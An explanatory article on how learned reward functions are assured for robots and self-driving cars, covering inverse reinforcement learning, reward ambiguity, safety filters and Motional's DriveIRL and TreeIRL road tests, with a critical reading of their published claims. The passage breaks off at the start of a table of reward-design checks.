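# Learned reward functions in healthcare, autonomous driving and assistive robots: assurance, verification and certification

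## How a robot learns its objective, and what has to be assured

A learned reward function is a numerical objective that a computer has fitted to human behaviour. Engineers use one when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it, such as a considerate lane change or a comfortable step in a powered leg brace. They collect demonstrations from people who do the task well, or ask people to choose between pairs of behaviours, and an algorithm searches for the objective that best accounts for the demonstrations or choices. The machine then chooses actions to score as highly as it can on that objective.

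Control theorists studied the problem from the 1960s as inverse optimal control, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell introduced it to AI research in 1998 as inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026), the technique has since been used for route planning in Google Maps and for cars in heavy traffic.

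If a route planner with a learned objective suggests a poor route, a driver may lose ten minutes. In an intensive-care unit, or in a robotic arm that feeds a disabled person, the same technique can injure someone, so whoever releases the product has to show beforehand that injury is unlikely enough. An engineer who wrote the objective by hand can at least point to the formula and defend each term. With a learned objective, someone has to show that the fitted numbers match what people wanted. It is an open question how much it helps if people can read those numbers.

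### The vocabulary, with one robot

As an example, a household robot carries a cup of tea from the kitchen to a person in an armchair. A state is the situation at one moment, including where the robot is, how full the cup is and where the dog is. An action is what the robot does next, such as rolling half a metre forward. The dynamics describe how an action turns one state into the next, often with some randomness because wheels slip. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions from the kitchen to the armchair.

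The reward function gives a number to each state, action or trajectory. The robot's software adds these numbers, usually with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is the rule the robot uses to pick its next action. Planning or reinforcement learning computes a policy that maximizes the expected total.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly to show why a robot might learn a reward instead of copying a person's actions. A robot that only copies an expert's turns has no guidance at an intersection the expert never visited, whereas one that has learned the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can still plan a good route there. The case for learning a reward is that it is expected to carry over to new situations, and this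 expectation is also the source of most of the difficulty in assuring one.

### From demonstrations and choices to numbers

Suppose three routes lead to the armchair, and the reward is −1 for every ten seconds of travel and −2 for crossing the rug, which stains. The most common way to connect such a reward with human behaviour is the maximum-entropy formula, which Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008:

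P(trajectory) = exp(r) / sum of exp(r) over all trajectories

Here r is the total reward of a trajectory. For the three routes it gives:

| Route | Seconds | Crosses rug | r | exp(r) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Along the wall | 20 | no | −2 | 0.135 | 67% |
| Across the rug | 10 | yes | −3 | 0.050 | 24% |
| Through the hall | 40 | no | −4 | 0.018 | 9% |

The formula describes a person who usually takes the best route and takes others exponentially less often the worse they are. Many distributions over routes would match the person's average travel time and average number of rug crossings. The formula gives the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond those averages.

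Learning reverses this calculation by starting with the carer's choices and finding the weights, here −1 and −2. Given a record of a carer who took the wall route 67 times in a hundred, the rug 24 times and the hall 9 times, the algorithm adjusts the two weights until the formula gives that record the highest possible probability. At that point, the model's average journey time (about 19 seconds) and share of trips that cross the rug (24 per cent) match the carer's. In practice, as Gammelli and colleagues describe, most algorithms alternate between updating the reward and computing the policy that suits it until neither changes. Where the dynamics involve chance, the formula also multiplies each trajectory's term by the probability of the state changes along it.

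The closely related Boltzmann model applies the same exponential to single decisions. The probability of an action grows with exp(βQ), where Q is the total reward the person can expect after taking it and β measures how consistently the person chooses well.

Some people cannot demonstrate a task but can say which of two attempts they prefer. Preference learning uses the Bradley–Terry formula for this:

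P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability of choosing the wall route over the rug route is 0.135 / (0.135 + 0.050), or 73 per cent. It depends only on the difference between the two rewards. A gap of one point gives 73 per cent, and a gap of two gives 88 per cent.

Each answer narrows the range of possible weights. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* that each choice by a perfectly consistent person gives a linear inequality. If the person prefers the wall route, the penalty for crossing the rug must be at least as large as the penalty for ten seconds of travel. They expressed demonstrations, corrections and emergency stops in the same form and tested how much each type of feedback narrowed the weights. With five queries of each type, demonstrations left the smallest region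 of possible weights, because one demonstration implies that the chosen path beats every alternative. With unlimited feedback, comparisons did best, because they can rank any trajectory against any other.

### Why the data do not fix the reward

Multiplying every reward by ten does not change which route is best. If every reward is zero, all routes tie, so a zero reward is consistent with any behaviour, as Gammelli and colleagues note. In the maximum-entropy model, doubling the rewards raises the probability of the wall route from 67 to 87 per cent, but a carer with the original rewards and twice the consistency would produce the same record.

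Potential-based shaping leaves more room for misreading a reward function. It assigns each state an arbitrary number, its potential Φ, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose a doorway has a potential of 5, every other place has a potential of 0, and γ = 0.9. The robot earns an extra 4.5 on entering the doorway and loses 5 on leaving it one step later. Discounted by one step, that loss is also 4.5, so the two cancel and no route becomes more or less attractive. A learning algorithm therefore has no basis for preferring the plain reward to the shaped one, but an auditor who reads the shaped one may conclude that the robot values doorways.

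Chance outcomes add another ambiguity. Suppose the kitchen has one wet tile on which the robot's wheels slip 10 per cent of the time. One reward deducts 1 point every time the robot crosses the tile, while another deducts 10 points only when it slips. Both deduct 1 point per crossing on average, so they predict the same behaviour in that kitchen. On a floor where the wheels slip half the time, the average deductions are 1 and 5 points, so the two rewards can predict different behaviour.

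Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, under the Boltzmann model and under maximum causal entropy (a version of the maximum-entropy model for environments with random outcomes), two rewards produce the same behaviour exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by redistributing reward among random outcomes. All those rewards rank every policy in the same order as long as the robot stays in the environment where it learned. Under the simpler assumption that the person always acts optimally, the data determine which policies are best but rarely how the others rank.

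*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and adds that the reward is also entirely free wherever the expert goes with probability zero. That last freedom is easy to overlook, and it accounts for a very ordinary failure. In the flat where the carer gave the demonstrations, the dog always slept on the rug. One candidate reward charges 2 points for crossing the rug, another charges 2 points for passing close to the dog, and on every route in that flat they agree to the decimal. Then the robot moves to a flat where the dog sleeps against the wall:

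| Route | Both rewards, first flat | Rug reward, second flat | Dog reward, second flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the wall | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| Across the rug | −3 | −3 | −1 |
| Through the hall | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The robot keeps to the wall under the rug reward but drives over the rug under the dog reward. No number of demonstrations from the first flat could have distinguished the two rewards.

Skalse and Abate show that changing the dynamics, even in a single state, removes the guarantee. They measure the distance between rewards from 0, for rewards that rank all policies alike, to 1, for exact opposites. However slight the change, some of the rewards that fit the demonstrations are at distance 1 from each other under the new dynamics. The same holds for a change of discount factor. In the doorway example, a planner that uses 0.5 instead of 0.9 counts a net gain of 4.5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2 points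 for every doorway it passes. These worst-case results establish that the data alone guarantee nothing about transfer, but not that a typical learned reward will fail. A reward restricted to a few sensible features has much less room to go wrong.

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly accepts the ambiguity and looks for ways to manage it. Demonstrations from a second environment with sufficiently different dynamics can resolve it in principle. Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment may not resolve the ambiguity, so their method chooses informative environments before it chooses questions. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of environment as an experiment. Its learner cycles through all available environments until its estimate is reliable, then requests expert demonstrations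 wherever the remaining uncertainty would do the most damage. It reached an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. The error across the available environments shrinks roughly as one over the number of rounds, but the proof assumes that the designers already know the right features, which in the flat example would include the dog.

When a second environment isn't available, someone still has to choose among the rewards that fit. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, group existing practice into three approaches: choosing a fitting reward arbitrarily, planning for the worst one, or averaging over them. They favour averaging, but find that giving equal weight to all rewards within fixed bounds, which seems neutral, favours some expert policies over others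 before any data arrive. Bajgar and colleagues keep a probability distribution over rewards, so that the robot can act cautiously where the candidates disagree. They observe that systems used on real roads generally rely on a single estimate instead. They tested their approach on small grid worlds, a highway simulator and video games, so it is still unproven on devices that touch people.

### When the model of the person is wrong

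People don't behave as these formulas assume. They value the near future disproportionately and treat risk in ways that no standard model captures. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate first asked how wrong the model of human behavior can be before the learned reward is wrong too, and they explained the answer plainly a year later.

*Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the assumption of perfect optimality as highly sensitive to error, the Boltzmann model as moderately robust, and maximum causal entropy as somewhere between. The theorems give more exact conditions. With the Boltzmann model, the learned reward still gives the right best policies as long as the person takes every action at least occasionally and the best one more often than any other. For the reward to rank all policies correctly,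 the algorithm can be wrong only about how consistent the person is. This stricter standard is often the relevant one, because real planners seldom find the exact optimum and have to choose well among imperfect plans.

None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. The discount factor is more worrying because designers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily, and it can be hard to establish afterwards which value a person was "using".

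Skalse and Abate prove that, for any continuous model of behaviour, an arbitrarily small deviation from the model can lead to a very large error in the reward. They add that the proof depends on people who are almost indifferent between all outcomes, which experts are unlikely to be. Villin and colleagues find a milder effect, with an extra loss proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. The two results are compatible because Villin and colleagues assume a limited set of known features and count lost reward across the environments being considered, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any reward. Much therefore depends on whether the chosen features are the right ones, which neither proof can establish for a particular ward or street.

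People's behaviour also changes as they practise, for example during their first week with a robotic arm. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier attempts to model imperfect people still assume that their behaviour stays fixed over time.

### What has to be assured, and where it can fail

A hazard is a state or action, identified in advance, that can lead to harm, such as holding hot tea over someone's lap. Verification shows that a system meets its stated requirements. For example, a thousand test runs can verify the requirement that a robot cross the rug in fewer than one trip in a hundred. Validation shows that the requirements are right for the people and the place, and it might reveal that this one should also have mentioned the dog. Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a product meets the rules for its market, which differ between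 medical devices, vehicles and care robots.

The safety case is the document that ties the evidence together. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) adopts a common definition, a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. AMLAS sets out six stages that run alongside development, from safety requirements through data and model learning to verification and deployment. When verification finds a failure, the team may have to go back to the data or the requirements. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to systems that learn from reward, using a delivery vehicle as its example. It finds that the stages can no longer be cleanly separated, because the reward influences which states the system explores and therefore affects data that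 was supposed to have been approved at an earlier stage.

For a learned reward, the argument in a safety case has to hold at four links.

*From data to reward.* The ambiguity and the wrong models of people both cause errors at this step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how standard methods can also mistake a means for a goal when people choose something for what they expect it to lead to, as a car buyer considers how each car will age. For example, a robot that sees a carer always head for the doorway may learn a reward for reaching the doorway itself. Errors in the robot's model of the world also affect the reward. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) treats them as a separate error term from the one caused by having too few answers, so asking the person more questions does not correct a bad world model.

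*From reward to policy.* An optimiser searches for high scores, and some of a flawed reward's highest scores come from its flaws. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyses this problem for generative models by splitting the learned reward into true acceptability and a spurious feature that happened to please people in the training data. Suppose people accept one option 90 per cent of the time and another 60 per cent of the time, but only the second has the spurious feature. With half the weight on each part, the rewards are 0.45 and 0.80. A system that maximises the reward therefore picks the second option and satisfies people 60 per cent of the time, whereas picking at random would satisfy them 75 per cent of the time. Gammelli and colleagues warn that planners exploit errors in a dynamics model in the same way, finding plans that look excellent only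 inside the model.

A robot's behaviour in the world can differ from what its policy produced in training, because sensors misread, wheels slip, and small errors can lead the robot into states that its training never covered. Many designs add a safety filter, a separate check that removes actions judged unsafe before the robot uses the learned reward to choose among the rest, and this filter needs its own evidence. Much of the evidence about how a policy will behave in the world comes from simulators, and *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* leaves the step from simulated training to a physical robot as future work.

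After release, a robot may move to another flat, its manufacturer may replace a motor, or a hospital may admit different patients. Given what Skalse and Abate prove about changed dynamics, evidence gathered before such a change does not automatically apply after it, so someone has to decide which changes reopen the safety case.

A team can verify much of the step from reward to policy by computation, because the reward and the policy are both inside the machine. The step from data to reward mostly needs validation, and only people can judge whether the learned reward is right.

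### Three meanings of "interpretable"

An objective that people can read seems clearly useful at that first link, but "interpretable" covers at least three properties, and a system can have one without the others.

A system has readable inputs if its reward depends on named quantities, such as seconds of travel or distance to the dog, instead of raw camera pixels. Readable inputs let a reviewer notice that something is missing, which would have been the decisive discovery in the tea example. But a neural network can still combine the inputs in a way nobody can follow.

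The reward itself may be readable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes the form of the reward from the form of the states and dynamics, and describes two common types: weighted sums of named components, whose relative importance people can inspect, and small decision trees, where each branch tests the state and action and each leaf gives a reward. "Minus one per ten seconds, minus two for the rug" is very easy to read, but it was wrong in the second flat if the carer cared about the dog, and a reader could not have known that from the formula. Shaping adds another problem, because a readable reward may contain terms, like the points for doorways, that have no effect on behaviour in one setting and a large effect in another.

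A robot's behaviour is predictable if a person who knows the system can say what it will do next. This depends as much on the planner, the dynamics and the room as on the reward. With two reward weights and three routes, a person can work out the best route by hand. In a house full of furniture, finding the best route under the same two weights takes a search. A person deciding whether to step in front of the robot needs to know what it will do, and can't work that out from a short reward formula without also running the planner.

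## A car planner with a learned score on the streets of Las Vegas

The planner in a self-driving car chooses the car's path and speed for the next several seconds, usually by scoring a set of options. Engineers have traditionally written the scoring formula by hand, and a change that helps in one kind of traffic often makes the car drive worse in another. In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) describe DriveIRL, a planner that learns the score from human drivers instead. They built it at Motional, a self-driving car company, and drove it on the Las Vegas Strip. In *TreeIRL*, Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) later compared it with a successor and two other planners over more than 500 miles in the same city.

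Both planners combine learned components with hand-written code. In the 2022 version of DriveIRL, only the score is learned, while TreeIRL also relies on a neural network that predicts how other road users will move. Because the parts are separate, an assessor can ask what each contributes to safety and which ones need scrutiny.

### Generate, filter, score

DriveIRL makes each decision in three steps. A hand-written generator produces 50 to 150 candidate trajectories along the route, ranging from a hard brake at 5 m/s² to a moderate acceleration of 1.5 m/s². A safety filter discards the candidates that fail a collision check. A neural network then scores the rest, and the car follows the highest-scoring one.

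Phan-Minh and colleagues cut 556 hours of expert driving in central Las Vegas into 182,032 scenes of 11 seconds each for the training data. They mainly wanted the car to learn to follow other traffic, so they left out scenes with lane changes. The car drove straight in 90 per cent of the remaining scenes and never moved in 29 per cent.

For each scene, the training program finds the candidate closest to what the human driver did and adjusts the network to make that candidate more probable under the maximum-entropy formula. The sum in the formula includes only the generated candidates, so the network learns to pick out the expert's choice from the alternatives this generator offers. The data contain no information about how it should score any others.

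Training also weights each scene by (1 − P)², where P is the probability the network currently gives the human-like candidate. A scene where P is 0.9 has a weight of 0.01 and one where P is 0.1 has a weight of 0.81, so training concentrates on the scenes that the network still gets wrong. This brought the car closer to the expert's path on turns, which were rare in the data. But the probabilities no longer estimate how often drivers would choose each option, so the scores can rank candidates but don't measure how strongly people preferred one to another.

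### Six readable inputs and 88,700 parameters

The network receives six inputs, and each has a plain meaning:

- **Time to collision** is the number of seconds before the car would hit another road user, calculated at six points along the candidate trajectory. Anything beyond four seconds counts as four.
- **Following information** covers the distance to the vehicle ahead, both speeds and the difference between them. It matters in slow traffic, where two cars can be very close and still have a long time to collision.
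- **Maximum jerk** is the fastest change in acceleration, which passengers feel as a jolt.
- **Maximum lateral acceleration** is the strongest sideways push.
- **Past coupling** joins the car's last second of movement to the candidate, so that the network can prefer plans that continue smoothly from what the car was doing.
- **Speed limit** records how far the car would be above or below the limit.

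A reviewer can see from this list, for example, that the network has no separate input for pedestrian crossings, although the time to collision does take pedestrians into account. The final step also looks easy to interpret, because the total score is a weighted sum of six numbers, one for each input.

However, the network has about 88,700 trained parameters between the inputs and that sum. It processes each input separately, then passes all six through an attention layer, which adjusts each one based on the others. The number labelled "time to collision" in the final sum therefore also depends on the speed limit, the jerk and the other inputs, so a large weight on it doesn't show that the planner puts a high value on keeping clear of other cars. A reviewer has to run the score to find out what it does in a given scene.

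Phan-Minh and colleagues tested a version without any interaction between the inputs, which would be easier to interpret one input at a time. They ran it in simulation with other variants on 1,000 randomly chosen scenes:

| Version of DriveIRL, without the safety filter | Scenes with a collision | Scenes with tailgating |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Without time to collision | 5.5% | 7.0% |
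| Without interaction between inputs | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Possibly unsafe training examples kept | 3.6% | 4.9% |

The separated version, which is more readable, collided in about 18 scenes, compared with one for the full network. A better separated design might close that gap. Removing time to collision hurt performance more than removing any other input. An assessor can conclude that the network relies heavily on it, but the experiment doesn't show how the network weighs a shorter time to collision against, for example, a smoother ride.

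The last row of the table concerns the training examples. The human drivers did not crash, but the generated candidate nearest to a human's path may pass closer to another car than the human did. Unless the program removes such candidates before it picks the example to learn from, the network learns to score them well. The learned score therefore reflects a safety judgement that engineers made when they prepared the data, and a safety case would have to defend that judgement as well as the demonstrations. The planner also did worse when the human's exact path was used as the example. Collisions rose to 1.2 per cent and the comfort score fell from 0.84 to 0.55, probably because the planner can never choose that exact path when it drives.

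### What the safety filter guarantees

For each candidate, the filter assumes that the car follows it for 1 second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², building up to that rate no faster than 3.5 m/s³. It assumes that every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s² from the start. The candidate passes if the distance to the vehicle ahead never falls below 1.5 m. The program repeats the check in every planning cycle, so if the assumptions hold, the car always has a safe way to stop.

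Suppose that both cars are travelling at 12 m/s (43 km/h) and that the candidate keeps to this speed. Without the limit on how quickly braking builds up, the distances are:

- The car behind covers 12 m in the first second and then 12² / (2 × 2.5) = 28.8 m while braking, which makes 40.8 m.
- The car ahead stops after 12² / (2 × 3.5) = 20.6 m.
- The car behind therefore needs 40.8 − 20.6 = 20.2 m to avoid contact, plus the margin of 1.5 m, or about 21.7 m in all.

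The gradual build-up of braking adds roughly 4 m, for a total of about 26 m.

If the car ahead instead brakes at 7 m/s², it stops in 10.3 m and the required gap grows to 32 m. A following car that started with a gap of 21.7 m and braked as the filter assumes would hit the stationary car at about 6.6 m/s, or 24 km/h. Braking this hard is quite possible, since the vehicle model in TreeIRL lets Motional's own car brake at up to 7 m/s².

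The car could still avoid a collision in this case, because the generator includes harder braking than the filter assumes. Braking at 5 m/s² after the same one-second delay, the car would stop with more than 5 m to spare. But the filter's check does not establish that the planner will choose the harder braking in time. The guarantee covers only lead cars that brake at 3.5 m/s² or less, and only if the perception software has detected the car ahead and measured its distance and speed correctly.

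In a cut-in, another driver can take away most of the gap in a moment, however carefully the planner kept it. Tomov and colleagues simulated 134 difficult cut-ins in which a car appeared abruptly at short range. DriveIRL collided in 34 per cent of them without the filter and in 16 per cent, or about 21, with it. The simulated cars replayed recorded movements and couldn't react, but the test counted only collisions that the planner could have avoided by slowing down.

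The filter makes driving somewhat less smooth. In simulations by Phan-Minh and colleagues on 3,000 test scenes, it cut collisions from 0.3 to 0.1 per cent and tailgating from 1.7 to 0.6 per cent, but it also lowered the comfort score from 0.830 to 0.815 and the progress score from 0.986 to 0.971. These losses were small, but those in later road tests were much larger. The test team recorded overly slow driving once every 5.85 miles without the filter and once every 2.84 miles with it, and discomfort once every 1.74 miles without it and once every 1.05 miles with it.

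Tomov and colleagues attribute this drawback to the generator. DriveIRL proposes much the same accelerations in every scene, so most candidates brake or accelerate too much for the situation. After the filter removes the unsafe ones, the network may have no comfortable option left to choose, and sometimes the filter removes every candidate.

The filter is still easier to assess than the network. Its assumptions are contained in a few numbers, and an assessor can check each against evidence, for example by measuring how often drivers in Las Vegas brake harder than 3.5 m/s². There is no comparable list of assumptions for the network's 88,700 parameters.

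### Tree search instead of a fixed menu

TreeIRL keeps the learned score and replaces the generator. It finds candidates that suit the scene with Monte Carlo tree search, which the Go program AlphaGo also used. The search covers only speed along the centre of the lane, so it doesn't plan lane changes. The planner chooses one of five jerk values between −2 and 2 m/s³ every half second of simulated time. Over an 8-second horizon, it makes 16 choices, which gives about 150 billion possible sequences. The search can examine only a tiny share of them.

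It builds a tree of possibilities in 400 rounds. In each round, the program starts from the present situation and moves down the tree by repeatedly taking the action with the highest value of

Q + P × √((total visits + 1) / (visits to this action + 1))

Here Q is the average result of the action so far. P is 0.2 for each of the five actions because the program weights them equally at first. Suppose the program has reached a given point 20 times and has chosen gentle braking 15 times, with an average result of −0.30, and steady speed once, with a result of −0.45. The formula gives −0.07 for braking and 0.20 for steady speed, so the program tries steady speed next, despite its poorer result. This keeps the search from settling too early on a plan that happened to look good.

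When a round reaches a new situation, the program estimates the rest of the journey with the intelligent driver model, a standard formula for following another car at a safe distance. It then updates the averages along the path. After 400 rounds, it takes the 100 most promising branches, extends each to 8 seconds, and uses the learned score to select the most human-like one.

Tomov and colleagues also tried a learned policy in place of the intelligent driver model. When they used it throughout, one search took 912 milliseconds on a laptop, compared with 10 milliseconds for the model's simple formula, and the car has to plan at least every 100 milliseconds. The learned policy was also too cautious, because it accounted only for the vehicle directly ahead and couldn't anticipate a cut-in.

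The search ranks its candidates with a formula whose weights engineers set by hand. A collision adds a large penalty, but TreeIRL as Motional tested it has no separate filter that rejects unsafe plans outright. The search also uses only the prediction network's most likely forecast for each car, and the forecast cars do not react to the planner's actions. TreeIRL therefore offers weaker formal assurance than DriveIRL with its filter, which provides some guarantees under stated conditions.

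Its scorer is also harder to interpret because its inputs include a learned numerical encoding of the whole scene, with no named features for a reviewer to check. Tomov and colleagues trained the scorer on 1,360 hours of driving and used the same design for the versions of DriveIRL in their comparison.

The paper says the search handles safety and progress and the learned score handles comfort, though it adds that each helps the other. In 134 cut-in simulations, the search alone collided in 31 per cent of cases, and the search with the learned score collided in 19 per cent. Because the learned score made that much difference to collisions, an assessor needs to examine its effect on safety as well as examining the search.

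### The road tests

DriveIRL's first road test was very short. Phan-Minh and colleagues report that the car drove itself for 8.8 miles without the filter, and the safety driver stepped in twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 miles, and the driver took over only in zones where the test rules required it.

The later comparison was much larger. Motional installed all four planners on Hyundai IONIQ 5 cars, with an experienced safety driver at the wheel and an engineer recording problems. The number of takeovers in the table follows from dividing the miles by the published rates:

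| | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | Tree search alone | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 64.3 | 87.9 | 115.8 | 268.4 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 1.43 | 6.76 | 7.68 | 17.89 |
| Safety takeovers | 45 | 13 | 15 | 15 |
| to avoid hitting the car ahead | 25 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| at traffic lights | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| because of a cut-in | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| for other reasons | 0 | 3 | 7 | 11 |
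| Miles per report of slow driving | 5.85 | 2.84 | none in 115.8 | 134.2 |
| Miles per report of discomfort | 1.74 | 1.05 | 1.40 | 2.42 |

With the filter, DriveIRL averaged one takeover every 6.76 miles. At that rate, it had about a 36 per cent chance of driving 6.9 miles without a takeover, as it did in 2022, so that run was weak evidence that the filter had solved the problem.

TreeIRL did best on takeovers and on the test team's reports of discomfort, but it did worse than DriveIRL on mild discomfort braking. A classifier that works from the car's recorded motion found one case in 64.3 miles for DriveIRL and one every 15.79 miles for TreeIRL. Tomov and colleagues therefore overstate their data when they write that the road results favour TreeIRL "across all metrics".

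The three named causes account for all 45 of DriveIRL's takeovers but only 4 of TreeIRL's 15. The published results don't give the causes of the other 11, which someone preparing a safety case for TreeIRL would want to know first.

### Two orders of magnitude?

Tomov and colleagues say that TreeIRL was about two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100) safer on the road than DriveIRL. The ratio for all safety takeovers is 17.89 / 1.43, or about 12.5. If takeovers occur independently and at a steady rate, the 95 per cent confidence interval for this ratio is roughly 7 to 22, so the data rule out a hundredfold improvement in takeovers overall.

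The figure of 100 comes only from takeovers to avoid hitting the car ahead. DriveIRL had one every 2.57 miles and TreeIRL had none in 268.4 miles, a ratio of more than 104. But with no events in that distance, TreeIRL's true rate could still be as high as one every 90 miles at the 95 per cent confidence level, which would make it 35 times better than DriveIRL. For takeovers related to traffic lights, the ratio is about 8.

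DriveIRL without its filter is also the weakest planner in the comparison. The improvement is a factor of 2.6 over DriveIRL with the filter and 2.3 over tree search alone. Both differences are probably real, but with so few takeovers the true factors could be anywhere between slightly above 1 and about 5. Motional also used one method to smooth the output of both DriveIRL versions and a lighter one for the two planners that search, because preliminary tests had suggested that these worked best for each. The comparison is therefore between complete systems rather than between their generators alone.

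The advantage had been much smaller in simulation. Each of the four planners collided in about 1 per cent of 7,051 scenes from recorded traffic. Motional then ran 717 harder scenes in a simulator that reproduces the car's full software and physics. DriveIRL had front collisions in 5 per cent of these and TreeIRL in 3 per cent.

Part of the discrepancy comes from comparing collisions in simulation with takeovers on the road. A safety driver takes over when the car seems about to do something dangerous, and when Motional replayed these moments in simulation, a substantial number would not have ended in a collision. Takeovers also affected the comfort figures, because drivers often braked sharply when they intervened. DriveIRL was among the most comfortable planners in simulation, and Tomov and colleagues think these interventions are the main reason it was less comfortable on the road.

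Traffic lights allow a closer comparison, since the event is nearly the same in both settings. DriveIRL ran about four times as many red lights as TreeIRL in the simulator and had about eight times as many traffic-light takeovers per mile on the road. The two planners ranked the same way in both settings, but the simulator underestimated the difference between them. This is worrying for a safety case, because most of the evidence about rare events has to come from simulation.

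### What 268 miles can show

The road tests show that a planner with a learned score can run in real time on a car in heavy traffic, and that some designs need far fewer interventions than others. They also revealed differences that simulation had missed. Tomov and colleagues recommend early road tests like these for choosing among experimental planners, and 268 miles seems enough for that.

The tests cannot show how often the car would crash without a safety driver. There were no collisions, but Tomov and colleagues point out that such tests will never have any, because the driver takes over first. Even a perfect record over this distance would be weak evidence, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that an event happens less than once in a million miles takes about three million miles without one. TreeIRL averaged one safety takeover every 18 miles, on routes in one city and without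 planned lane changes.

MITRE's *Transportation Safety of Highly Automated Vehicles from Design to Deployment* (2021) argues that miles driven are not enough to prove safety. It also cites research that people make poor safety drivers because they need time to understand a situation before they can respond. A takeover count can therefore miss dangerous moments as well as include harmless ones. It is also unclear how much of the old mileage still counts as evidence of safety after each new version of the software. Motional retrains the scorer when the search settings change, so even an adjustment to hand-written code can alter the learned score.

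### Learned critics in commercial services

According to Hyundai Motor Group's *Motional’s Las Vegas Robotaxi Pilot*, Motional's robotaxi now uses a new end-to-end system of what Motional calls Large Driving Models instead of the published planner, so the results for TreeIRL do not measure the current system. Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment* (2026) describes a supervised passenger service on the Las Vegas Strip and a fully driverless service planned for 2026, with a safety case to support the driverless service. Motional reports more than 2 million autonomous miles across several generations of vehicles without an at-fault incident.

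Motional's chief executive, Major (2025), explains in *Why an Exceptional Coach is Needed for Autonomous Vehicles* that the driving models learn partly by copying expert drivers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which they drive billions of simulated miles and receive rewards or penalties for what they do. She does not say who sets the rewards, or whether Motional learns any of them from people. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether the ambiguity of learned rewards affects the system.

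Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has used a design closer to DriveIRL's. An older Aurora post, *AI Alignment*, describes software that proposes many possible behaviours and then ranks them. Another, *AI Transparency*, lists maximum-entropy IRL and preference learning among the methods that the company says it has long discussed using on the road. Aurora also holds its driving system to fixed traffic rules, reasoning that the traffic code is clear about some things but doesn't cover others, such as how quickly to slow down after another car cuts in.

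Waymo, which runs the largest of these services, has published the most about its learned evaluator. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) divides its AI into a Driver, a Simulator and a Critic. The Critic is a model that judges the quality of driving. It takes part in two processes:

- In simulation, the Simulator and the Critic together train the Driver by reinforcement learning, with rewards or penalties for its actions.
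- On the road, the Critic flags poor driving in the records of driverless trips. Waymo generates better alternatives, trains the Driver on them and tests the result in simulation, where the Critic checks whether the problem has gone.

In DriveIRL, the learned score runs in the car and ranks the options at every decision. Waymo uses its Critic in training and review instead, so a reviewer examining the car's software would find only a driving model that the Critic helped shape.

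Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists what the Critic looks for, including safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth turns and comfortable braking. The company writes that without a strong Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". Yet Waymo's 2025 description says that the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic all derive from the same underlying model. If that model misrepresents a situation, the Driver may handle it badly and the Critic may still score the result highly. Using the Critic both to train the Driver and to check the fixes adds to this risk, because training pushes the Driver towards whatever the Critic scores highly, even when the score is wrong.

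Waymo has other checks. A separate layer in the car blocks any proposed trajectory that violates physical limits or traffic laws, and people review the evidence before each release. In an interview for Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, argued that competitors take a risk by relying on a single end-to-end system.

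This layer has the same job as DriveIRL's filter, but Waymo calls it AI-based and says that it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. It may well recognise dangers that a few fixed braking rates would miss. But an outsider can work out by hand when DriveIRL's guarantee fails, as in the example of the car that brakes at 7 m/s². In its two posts, Waymo gives no comparable assumptions for its own layer and doesn't report how often the Critic misses bad driving.

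## Auditing a driving reward for the risks it accepts

Some of a planner's faults are visible in its reward function before the planner is road-tested in a car. For example, if a reward function gives 1 point for every 10 m of travel and deducts 5 points for a crash, driving 100 m and then hitting a wall scores 5 points, while staying parked scores nothing.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, used this sort of calculation to audit published driving rewards. They collected 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, most from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. They studied ten in detail and wrote to the original researchers for information the publications left out. All ten rewards are hand-written formulas that anyone can read.

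### Eight checks

| Check | Sign of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
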